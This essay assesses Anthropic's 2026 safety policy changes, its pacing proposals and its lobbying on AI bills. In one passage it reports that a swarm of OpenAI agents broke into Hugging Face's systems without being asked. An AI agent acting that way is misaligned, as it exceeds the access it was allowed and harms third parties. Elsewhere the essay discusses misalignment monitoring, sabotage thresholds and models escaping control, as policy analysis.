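| Help a novice make a known type of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help experts make a new weapon far deadlier than past catastrophes | Apply ASL-3-strength protections to more kinds of use, and advise governments | Protections that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to get round |
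| Sabotage the company's own work, with lasting harm | Describe the models' abilities and the monitoring in its Risk Reports | A strong argument that the models won't do it |
| Double the pace of AI progress | Security research, full logging of AI development, tests of alignment, outside review | A strong argument covering state-backed thieves, rogue employees and the AI's own aims |

The middle column sets a minimum, part of which Anthropic already met. The right-hand column lists what the company believes safety requires. In the last row, for example, it thinks a developer will probably need controls that stop even its own chief executive from misusing a model.

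An appendix still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or is about to have a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, every competitor at that level can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic can't yet match them. A single careless competitor that is close enough releases Anthropic from both duties, so neither covers a close race in which careful developers would have to pause while others continued without strong protections. Anthropic says such a race has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

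Anthropic also removed a lower threshold for AI research. Under version 2.2, if a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks of misalignment to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 has only one threshold for AI research, the much higher one in the last row of the table.

Anthropic kept many procedures. A Responsible Scaling Officer still oversees the policy, staff can report breaches anonymously, and an outside firm checks about once a year that the company has followed its own procedures. Anthropic also added two publications, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and a Risk Report. The roadmap lists safety goals on which the company will grade itself, and which it describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments". The Risk Report, published every three to six months, assesses the overall danger of Anthropic's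 models, including some that only its staff can use, and explains why the company is going ahead. If the explanation depends heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, the directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it.

Three revisions followed within about three months. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2 let the trust ask for outside review of a Risk Report. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026 and was still the latest at the start of July, redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

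### The company's reasons

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, gave the main reason in a *Time* interview quoted by Mowshowitz. The company felt that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were "blazing ahead". He denied that the change was a U-turn. The company adds in the policy that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

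Anthropic gave the other two reasons in its announcement. The first is that the thresholds turned out to be blurred. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But it couldn't show that the risk was high either, even after supporting a long laboratory trial, and by the time such a trial ends there is a more powerful model. The second is that no company can meet the highest security standards by itself. RAND, an American research institute, ranks defences against the theft of model weights from level 1 to level 5, and says that level 5, which would stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible".

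The argument from blurred thresholds is weaker than it looks, because a cautious company can act without being certain that a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic did so when it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Uncertainty does make it hard to persuade a government that a danger has arrived, which Anthropic had hoped the thresholds would help it do.

On security, Karnofsky writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. He sees no plausible way of being secure against states by then without pausing, "potentially for years", or doing something equivalent. This shows that the pause would have been long, but it is hardly a reason to give up a commitment to pause, which exists for the case in which a company can't put the required safeguards in place.

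The case for the change therefore depends almost entirely on Kaplan's reason, that stopping alone does no good. The founders' general argument for being at the frontier starts from the same claim, so anyone who accepts that argument should probably accept the change too. Karnofsky allows that a pause might one day be the best way to warn people of the danger, but he doesn't want Anthropic bound to one in advance. With evidence as unclear as it is now, he expects that people would mostly see a pause as a false alarm.

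He also makes a point that doesn't depend on what rivals do. If finding that a model has crossed a threshold would stop the company's work, the people who decide are under pressure to find that it hasn't. This is a real defect, but it comes from letting a company judge its own models, and one remedy would have been to let somebody else judge them. Anthropic instead continued to judge its own models and removed the requirement to stop, though it says it would like more outside review and that no well-established organisations yet do this work.

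### "Binding ourselves to the mast"

Karnofsky concedes that people could easily think Anthropic had irrevocably committed itself, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". But he points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that the non-profit METR, with which he had developed the idea in 2023, suggested escape clauses in its introductory post.

In 2023, someone complained online that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that it was hard to take such a person seriously and that the conditions were "very clear". After Anthropic rewrote the policy, he said in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had meant only that the text drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone answered that someone who can change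 a commitment at any time hasn't made one. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new policy, supports Habryka's account. He says that much of the original text and many of his colleagues' statements in 2023 and 2024 presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than he now thinks made sense. He calls this poor judgement and counts himself among those at fault. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, accused the company of using the promise to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to consider compulsory ones. Thomas agreed that the promise had played some part in recruitment but disputed the last accusation, because he saw voluntary rules as a way to get such rules into law.

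Karnofsky asked for specifics about who had promised what, and who had made important plans because of those promises, and said he had seen surprisingly few. The request is reasonable, but most of the people best placed to answer it are his colleagues.

Critics also say that Anthropic dropped the promise just as it began to constrain the company. The dates are consistent with this. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the junior-researcher threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later Anthropic had dropped that threshold. Staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on the day version 3.0 took effect.

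The shared date may be a coincidence, since Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, and Thomas says staff could read early discussion of something similar in January 2025. A year of drafting rules out a panic over one model, but it does little to answer the critics' charge, because the company drafted the change with this problem in mind. Anthropic says it chose to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". For that year, some of the people in charge of the promise to the public wanted to replace it.

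This is evidence both for and against Anthropic's sincerity. Anthropic had a chance to show that it would make an enormous sacrifice because it had promised to, and it withdrew the promise before it had to make one. But a company that cared only about appearances could more easily have kept the famous promise, continued to find that no model quite crossed the line, and used the 2024 exception if necessary.

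Williams and Freund changed their minds for roughly this reason. Their first reaction was "rather negative", mostly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They then compared three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, which in its own view would mean losing its influence. It could keep the promise but invoke the exception, which would tempt it to play down the risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third option, and they note that the company didn't lower any existing protection and that Risk Reports cover models still inside the company. They still worry that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" and that other developers will drop similar promises without adopting the reports.

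They had never thought a pause likely, so they had little to lose. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and he compares this to the earlier belief that it would not release the best models. He thanks the company for admitting the change in advance and doesn't want it to pause merely because it once said it would. But he objects to believing its next promise: "From this point, there are no commitments, only statements of intent." He thinks outsiders can either trust the leaders to decide well or not, and that the text of the policy adds little either way. He has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever takes a long pause that significantly harms its own interests.

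### What a Risk Report can and can't do

The new arrangement depends on publicity. By April 2026 Anthropic had marked two of its roadmap goals as met: launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. A company can be fairly sure of meeting goals like those, although Anthropic then replaced the first with more detailed ones.

Anthropic claimed in its Risk Report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR reviewed this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident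 that a higher risk would have been discovered. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review counts in favour of the new system, because outsiders saw material that the public couldn't and published an unflattering opinion of it. Their findings are less comforting. If the models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to do great harm, they will become less safe as Anthropic spends tens of billions of dollars improving them.

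The policy also sets no penalty for a bad review. Outside reviewers comment, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. The old rules were at least supposed to stop work until somebody had made a satisfactory case. Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on open reporting but worried in February about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. Development continued after METR's verdict in October, which could have been such a moment.

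### Slowing down together

In September 2026 Amodei shifted from talking about stopping AI development to arguing for slowing it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that two developments persuaded him. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next ones. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, though nobody had asked them to. He thinks a more capable swarm with similar aims could have done catastrophic damage.

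He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check what it says about safety.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

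Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. The other two need partners.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. This is consistent with the February policy, since Kaplan had said only that it was useless for Anthropic to stop alone. It also partly addresses a complaint critics made at the time, that if incentives were forcing the company to give up a safety rule, it should be loudly calling for those incentives to change.

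In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the media scholar Dave Karpf agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning it and preparing to sell shares. He asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Amodei wants governments to compel the first step and take part in the others, so his proposal isn't pure self-regulation. But a limit on speed would benefit whichever company was ahead when it took effect, and that September the leader was arguably Anthropic.

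On 18 September, within a week of the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

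The suit supports Amodei's warning that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. It doesn't excuse a company for failing to slow down alone, because the subscribers object to an agreement, and a company that delays training its next model on its own has made no agreement.

### What investors heard

The S-1 came six weeks after the essay. Mowshowitz concludes from it that Anthropic will let the evaluators in but won't limit the pace of frontier development on its own. He also reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and says the company warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

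In the essay, Amodei had written that the same process "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". That is hard to reconcile with treating it as something the business can't survive without. But companies do have to tell investors about any way they might fall behind, and "closing the loop" can mean anything from letting Claude write code for the next Claude to leaving the whole job to it. Amodei later drew this distinction himself. In a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he calls it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let AI build its successors without human intervention and understanding, which he names "full RSI". On that reading, the company plans to pursue the process but stop short of full RSI, though nobody has yet set the point at which it must stop.

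On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said the company would control the pace of development and deployment until it was confident that AI was safe and under human control, according to 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽 "AI 개발·배포 속도 조절하면서 성공하겠다"*, which cites Reuters. He said it would also build an incredibly successful business at the same time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026) reports a promise not to let business or political pressure set the pace.

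Neither report describes him as making this conditional on what competitors do. Taken literally, his statement restored most of what the company removed in February and went further, because the old promise contained an exception. The missing condition may have an innocent explanation. A ceremony is a poor occasion for detailed qualifications, and a company facing a lawsuit over an alleged agreement has good reason not to mention its rivals. "Controlling the pace" could also mean almost anything short of full speed.

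### Six weeks and fourteen days

Eleven days later, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he said the delay was mainly to make the weights more secure and improve the model's alignment, that no incident had prompted it, and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

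This is the first time the company has announced a delay to training, rather than to release, for such reasons. The old policy would have required a similar halt to scaling while security caught up, but this one is shorter and the company chose its timing. The delay is stronger evidence of sincerity than anything Amodei said at the listing. However, the evidence for it is still his own account, and outsiders can't see whether the computers would have been ready in November anyway. The embedded evaluators, who have since started work, could find out.

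Anthropic won't use any model that advances the frontier for research meant to make future models more capable during the first 14 days after training it. In the same essay, Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least at first. BNN Bloomberg attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic also decides for itself which models advance the frontier, and it normally spends some weeks testing and refining a new model anyway, so the 14-day wait may delay its research very little. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and a small first step.

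Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who thinks the company should stop, estimates how much time the step would gain. He assumes that it takes six more generations of Claude to reach the point where nobody can halt the process, and that nothing that happens during the waits advances capabilities. Humanity then gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. On the same assumptions, Amodei's recommended period would gain between 360 and 540 days, which is about the lower half of the "year or two" that he said in September would make a great difference. By this measure, Anthropic has adopted between a sixth and a quarter of the delay its chief executive recommends.

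### Whether the statements fit together

| Date | Statement | Would Anthropic slow down alone? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | RSP 1.0 | Yes, if safeguards aren't ready, except in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | RSP 2.0 | Yes, unless a rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | RSP 3.0 | Only with a clear lead, or if all close rivals are strong on safety |
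| September 2026 | First pacing essay | No, apart from admitting evaluators |
| October 2026 | S-1, as Mowshowitz reads it | No, apart from admitting evaluators |
| 19 November 2026 | Speech at the listing | Yes, with no condition reported |
| 30 November 2026 | Second pacing essay | A little: six weeks once, and 14 days for each new frontier model |

From February onwards, Anthropic's written statements mostly agree that the company wants everyone to slow down together and will take only limited steps if others do not. The small steps of 30 November go further towards what Anthropic's critics want than Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1 would suggest. The speech is inconsistent with the written statements, and shareholders who heard it and had also read the prospectus could reasonably have wondered which to believe, though lawyers had checked only the prospectus.

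In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes that AI can be built safely. He adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But the case for version 3.0 was that a careful company that stops alone leaves careless ones to shape the future. That argument would be just as strong if Anthropic lost faith in its own methods, since its rivals might well still trust theirs. Karnofsky allows that stopping alone can sometimes be right. If so, Anthropic could usefully say when. If not, it has already explained why it wouldn't keep the promise in Amodei's essay.

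## Lobbying: support for AI regulation and the charge of self-interest

Anthropic's leaders say that it would do little good for one company to stop developing AI while others race ahead. If they are right, laws that bind every developer matter more than Anthropic's promises about its own conduct, and its lobbying should show how much it wants such laws.

Economists have long been suspicious of companies that ask for regulation. In regulatory capture, a company shapes rules to protect itself from competitors. George Stigler, whose 1971 article made the idea famous, gave the example of state limits on truck weights, which benefited the railways. A railway executive could speak sincerely about damage to the roads while supporting limits that came at no expense to him.

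It matters whether Anthropic backs rules that would restrict and burden it, or rules that mainly burden others. These can be hard to tell apart, because a rule that applies to every developer may still favour the largest. Suppose an audit law cost every developer $20 million a year (an invented figure). Anthropic could easily absorb that, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend a fifth of its revenue on audits. Exempting small companies would remove that advantage, so a bill's thresholds deserve as much attention as its penalties.

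A law may also require only what Anthropic already does. Supporting it is then a small sacrifice, although the company would lose the freedom to stop, which has some value given that it has changed its voluntary promises before.

### California's SB 1047

In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate committee that the law should require testing and auditing at regular points during a model's training, and that models should have to meet set standards before release. A year later California legislators considered similar requirements in SB 1047, a bill introduced by the state senator Scott Wiener that would have covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan that gave "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe, and the state could have sued over a bad plan before anybody was hurt.

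Anthropic wrote to legislators in July 2024, offering to support the bill if they amended it. It wanted the state to stop prescribing precautions and focus on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". Under its proposal, the attorney general could sue only once a disaster had happened or was imminent. Anthropic also opposed a new state agency with the power to set and enforce safety requirements, arguing that the field had no established best practices. It cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which was less than a year old and had proved ambiguous in many places when staff first applied it to a product.

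The ambiguities were real, and a legislature could easily have written bad practices into law. But under Anthropic's amendments, a company with a careless plan would have faced no penalty until a catastrophe occurred, when a fine would do little good. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's testimony from the year before, or with the company's resolution in "Core Views" to act as though the pessimistic case might be true.

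Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, also objected to Anthropic's tactics. Some of the amendments touched on the work of every committee in the legislature, which would have given each committee another chance to kill the bill. Tegmark called this "a cynical procedural move straight out of Big Tech's playbook". An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company wanted to refocus the bill on frontier safety, and that the existing version could "blunt America's competitive edge". One critic says that Anthropic also lobbied hard against a rule requiring companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers. The rule would hardly have affected Anthropic, but it would have affected Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors.

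By the same critic's count, legislators met five of Anthropic's nine requests in full and three in part. In an August letter, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it wasn't certain. It did not formally support the bill in the letter. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

Amodei gave his account in a post in December 2026, after Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about safety laws and should now be judged on what they did. According to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, Amodei said he had thought a veto almost certain unless at least one large developer supported the bill or stayed neutral, and that the other large developers detested it. He said he had personally drafted several alternative structures for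 the bill, written most of the letter proposing amendments and called the governor.

This is plausible, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. Among the large developers, only Elon Musk's xAI was comparably favorable to it. But Anthropic came to favor the bill only after asking legislators to remove the provisions that would have constrained it most, and the governor vetoed the weaker version.

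### Disclosure laws, and a ban on state rules

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. In a newspaper article, Amodei called the plan "far too blunt an instrument", as quoted in Weinberg's *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he argued that the technology would change in far less than ten years and that the ban could leave nobody actively overseeing it. He asked Congress and the White House for a national transparency standard. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

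Anthropic stood to gain from the ban, which would have spared it every state safety law for a decade, so its opposition is some evidence against the charge of self-interest. Opponents of regulation thought Amodei had underestimated the burden of state laws. The policy researcher Matthew Mittelsteadt warned in the libertarian magazine Reason that fifty separate transparency laws might even make models "less legible". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute added that the leading state proposals went well beyond transparency, to audits and in some cases criminal penalties. Amodei didn't want those either. He had written in his article opposing the ban that state laws should focus narrowly on transparency and not be "overly prescriptive or burdensome". That position excluded the compulsory audits he had recommended to the Senate in 2023.

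California's next attempt, SB 53, was the kind of law he had in mind. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it about three weeks before Newsom signed it in September 2025. Anthropic already published a framework, so the law required little new from it. The heaviest duties fall only on developers with revenue above $500 million, which makes the law a poor way to hold back start-ups.

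Jack Clark, a co-founder who then led Anthropic's policy work, wrote in June 2025 that New York's RAISE Act seemed to allow multi-million-dollar fines for "minor, technical violations", and that this was "a real risk to smaller companies". But the bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power. Alex Bores, its sponsor in the state assembly, replied that lobbyists were already falsely calling it a burden on start-ups and that Clark was perpetuating this claim. He added that courts usually save maximum fines for severe violations.

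One critic calls Clark's statement a lie. It can be read more generously, because a young company can spend $100 million on computing and still be small beside Google. But most people who read the post would have pictured a much smaller company, and a head of policy discussing the bill should have told them about the threshold. Clark's complaint was also close to one that the White House's David Sacks makes against Anthropic, that safety rules hurt small companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version of the bill closer to California's law that December, and Amodei now lists RAISE among the laws his company helped to pass.

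Amodei says in the December post that after SB 53 Anthropic pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that it played a key part in passing SB 315 in Illinois, which he calls the strongest law in the country. If his account is accurate, it counts against the idea that Anthropic supports only laws it already obeys.

The company has also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a group of campaign committees funded by technology investors and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws and the candidates who favoured them. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which backs candidates on the other side. By the third quarter of that year, Anthropic was taking in $20 million every three hours, so the gift was a small financial sacrifice. Publicly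 opposing people close to the administration was a greater risk, because Anthropic sells to the government and depends on its goodwill.

### "Policy on the AI Exponential"

On 10 June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that Amodei now wanted "more serious and binding regulation". Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company had earlier settled for transparency because nobody could yet say what form the dangers would take. He argued that detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, whereas disclosure would supply the evidence for better laws later. He thought Mythos Preview had now supplied that evidence by showing that a model could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security.

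Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed requiring qualified outsiders to test any model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. If the results showed unacceptable risks, the government could block the model. Amodei wanted that power limited to the four dangers and protected against political favouritism. Developers would also have to guard their models' weights and report serious incidents promptly.

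Such a law would bind Anthropic as much as any other company, since its models would be among the first covered. It would probably also help Anthropic commercially. A compulsory version of FAR.AI's jailbreak tests, for example, would have hurt Google and xAI much more than Anthropic. A company that has already paid for good safeguards naturally favors a law that makes its rivals pay for them too. The public may benefit from the same law, and Anthropic's "race to the top" depends on cases where it does.

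Amodei writes in the essay that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI may become a "country of geniuses" within a year or two. He also says that AI may come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and need harsher rules, but adds, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves." If he is right about how fast Congress and AI move, a law designed for the dangers of mid-2026 could take effect after worse ones have emerged. That would be less of a problem if the law let officials tighten the rules as AI improved.

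### The draft that Politico published

The Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its sponsors. The bill would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) notes that its requirements vary with the size of the developer. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Obernolte and his colleagues took the bill from a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act.

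On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a different bill, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, describes an unfinished 37-page document that never names the company. The draft applied to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and required an outside evaluation every 180 days. In that respect it was stricter than the laws already in force, but its provisions for stopping a dangerous model were much weaker than those in Amodei's June essay.

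| | Amodei's essay, June 2026 | The draft, last edited 29 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Private evaluators that certify themselves and register with the Commerce Department |
| Standards for the testers | Yes | None, and the department has no power to set them later |
| Risk that justifies blocking | "Unacceptable", in light of outside testing | Foreseeable and imminent: over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
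| Who can block a model | The government, with protection against arbitrary decisions | A federal court, at the department's request, for 45 days at first |

The harm also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the fee didn't depend on the result (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Evaluators would have to tell the department about an imminent danger within 72 hours.

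Safety advocates objected most to the evaluators and the court. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which would require evaluators to meet standards. Bullock argued that without standards, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". This worry has a precedent in the rating agencies that gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities before 2008 while taking fees from the banks that sold them.

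To block a model, the department would have to make its own detailed case to a judge, who would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, noted that nothing in the draft required the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk. Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and concluded that a court order against a model would probably be harder to get than it is now.

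Hashim grants that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on security, escaped models and automated AI research, and that the two bills override state law to a mostly similar extent. He finds the draft's rigidity indefensible, because it would have removed many state rules and left only Congress able to strengthen the federal ones. This is the same timing problem as in Amodei's essay, and Anthropic's own lobbyists had made it worse.

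### How Anthropic answered

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement at length. Cimino said that a few congressional offices had asked what the June proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. He accepted that the wording on state law needed work and promised to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He defended the court's role in guarding against abuse of "substantial" power, but agreed that the bar mustn't be "so high that the power never gets used". He said that the casualty and damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

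Cimino also pointed out that some members of Congress won't vote for an AI law unless it restrains the states. It was hard to pass anything in Congress, where in September Republican senators had blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But that is a better reason to concede something to the members who want to restrain the states than to give up standards for evaluators, which a bill with a Republican sponsor already contained.

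Cimino had said that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard, and Mowshowitz thought the draft was far from one. He wants officials to be able to take a model down before arguing the case in court, because some mistakes with AI can't be undone. He also doubts that anyone treats a text circulated in Congress as a mere illustration, since legislators reasonably take it as a sign of what the company would accept.

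In his December post, Amodei added that he hadn't read the draft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he said staff had gone beyond their task by producing what looked like a complete bill, and had made its language on state law too broad. He accepted responsibility for the mistakes and said that in a real push for a law, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington.

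If so, he didn't personally ask for one thing in June and the opposite in September. It is still surprising that nobody showed him the text. Influence over policy is one of the main benefits supposed to justify building frontier models, and here Anthropic was telling legislators how to regulate them.

Hashim's simpler explanation is that Anthropic was protecting itself from a "capricious executive branch" that had targeted it. The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came two days after the June essay became news, and the company was also in conflict with the Defense Department. Any company treated that way would want a judge involved. But fear of the executive doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves, since independent standards would also have protected Anthropic against an official with a grudge.

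In his second pacing essay, six weeks after the leak, Amodei named five elements of an effective law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the frontier. The last three went well beyond the draft. Cimino had said in October that the ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. That is fair, but it doesn't explain the choice of self-certification, which involved an old idea.

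### Two accusations that don't fit together

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a frenzy of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. He has since argued that safeguards for advanced systems could weigh more heavily on small companies and independent developers. In December, Amodei's account of his lobbying provoked similar anger. One social media user, quoted by 华尔街见闻, asked why the head of a private AI company was designing American law. Others suspected he wanted to suppress open models, which anyone can download and run.

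The charge of self-interest is most persuasive when applied to open models. A developer who has published a model's weights can't guard them from thieves or recall them after a failed test, so a law that required either could keep the most capable open models off the market. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, would gain customers. But an open model's safeguards are easier to remove, so someone worried about biological weapons would want much the same law. Anthropic's support for controls on exporting advanced chips to China also fits both explanations. The controls cost it almost nothing and hold back some of its competitors, but Amodei has also said he fears authoritarian governments with powerful AI.

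Regulatory capture is a poor explanation for the rest of Anthropic's record. A company that wanted to keep competitors out of the market would ask for licences, a powerful agency and expensive paperwork for everyone. Anthropic opposed the agency proposed in SB 1047, endorsed a law that exempts small developers from its main duties, and drafted a bill that requires no licences, even for evaluators. These measures most affect Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, which can all afford the legal costs.

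Safety advocates accuse Anthropic of weakening the rules it claims to want. Their account fits SB 1047, Clark's attack on RAISE and the leaked draft. It doesn't fit Anthropic's opposition to the ban on state laws, because a company that wanted to escape regulation could have kept quiet. It also doesn't explain the gift to Public First Action or the campaigns for stronger state laws, though a cynic could put some of this down to pleasing employees, many of whom care about safety and would be expensive to replace.

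The accusations that Anthropic wanted heavy rules as a barrier against competitors and that it diluted those rules can't both be the whole truth, because diluting the rules weakens the barrier. A critic could reconcile them by arguing that Anthropic wants rules just heavy enough to burden others and light enough to leave it alone. SB 53 roughly fits that description, but the companies it burdens are in little danger of going out of business.

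Anthropic has usually supported disclosure and outside testing, but has been wary of letting public officials punish or stop it before any harm occurred. It objected to that power in California in 2024 and made it harder to use in the 2026 draft. The June essay is the main exception. Anthropic's experience with officials gave it good reason to distrust them in 2026, but it had no such experience in 2024, when its worry about clumsy regulators also suited its commercial interests.

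Williams and Freund of GovAI thought Anthropic's reasoning called for stronger advocacy. A company that won't pause unless its rivals do has more reason than most to want a regulator that can halt all developers, including itself, and to say so even when legislators would accept less. Seven months after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, its lobbyists were circulating a bill under which it would have been very difficult to halt any developer.

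Amodei said in December that he would lobby in person in the states and in Washington over the coming months. Cimino has already promised to narrow the clause on state law. Licensing evaluators and letting officials raise the standards as models improve would burden Anthropic more, so whether Amodei asks Congress for those measures will be better evidence of what the company wants.

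## The refusal to loosen limits on military use

In February 2026 the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic three days to drop its last two restrictions on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused. The government then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. The resulting lawsuits made months of private emails public, so outsiders know more about this decision than about most others the company has made.

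### Two limits on paper

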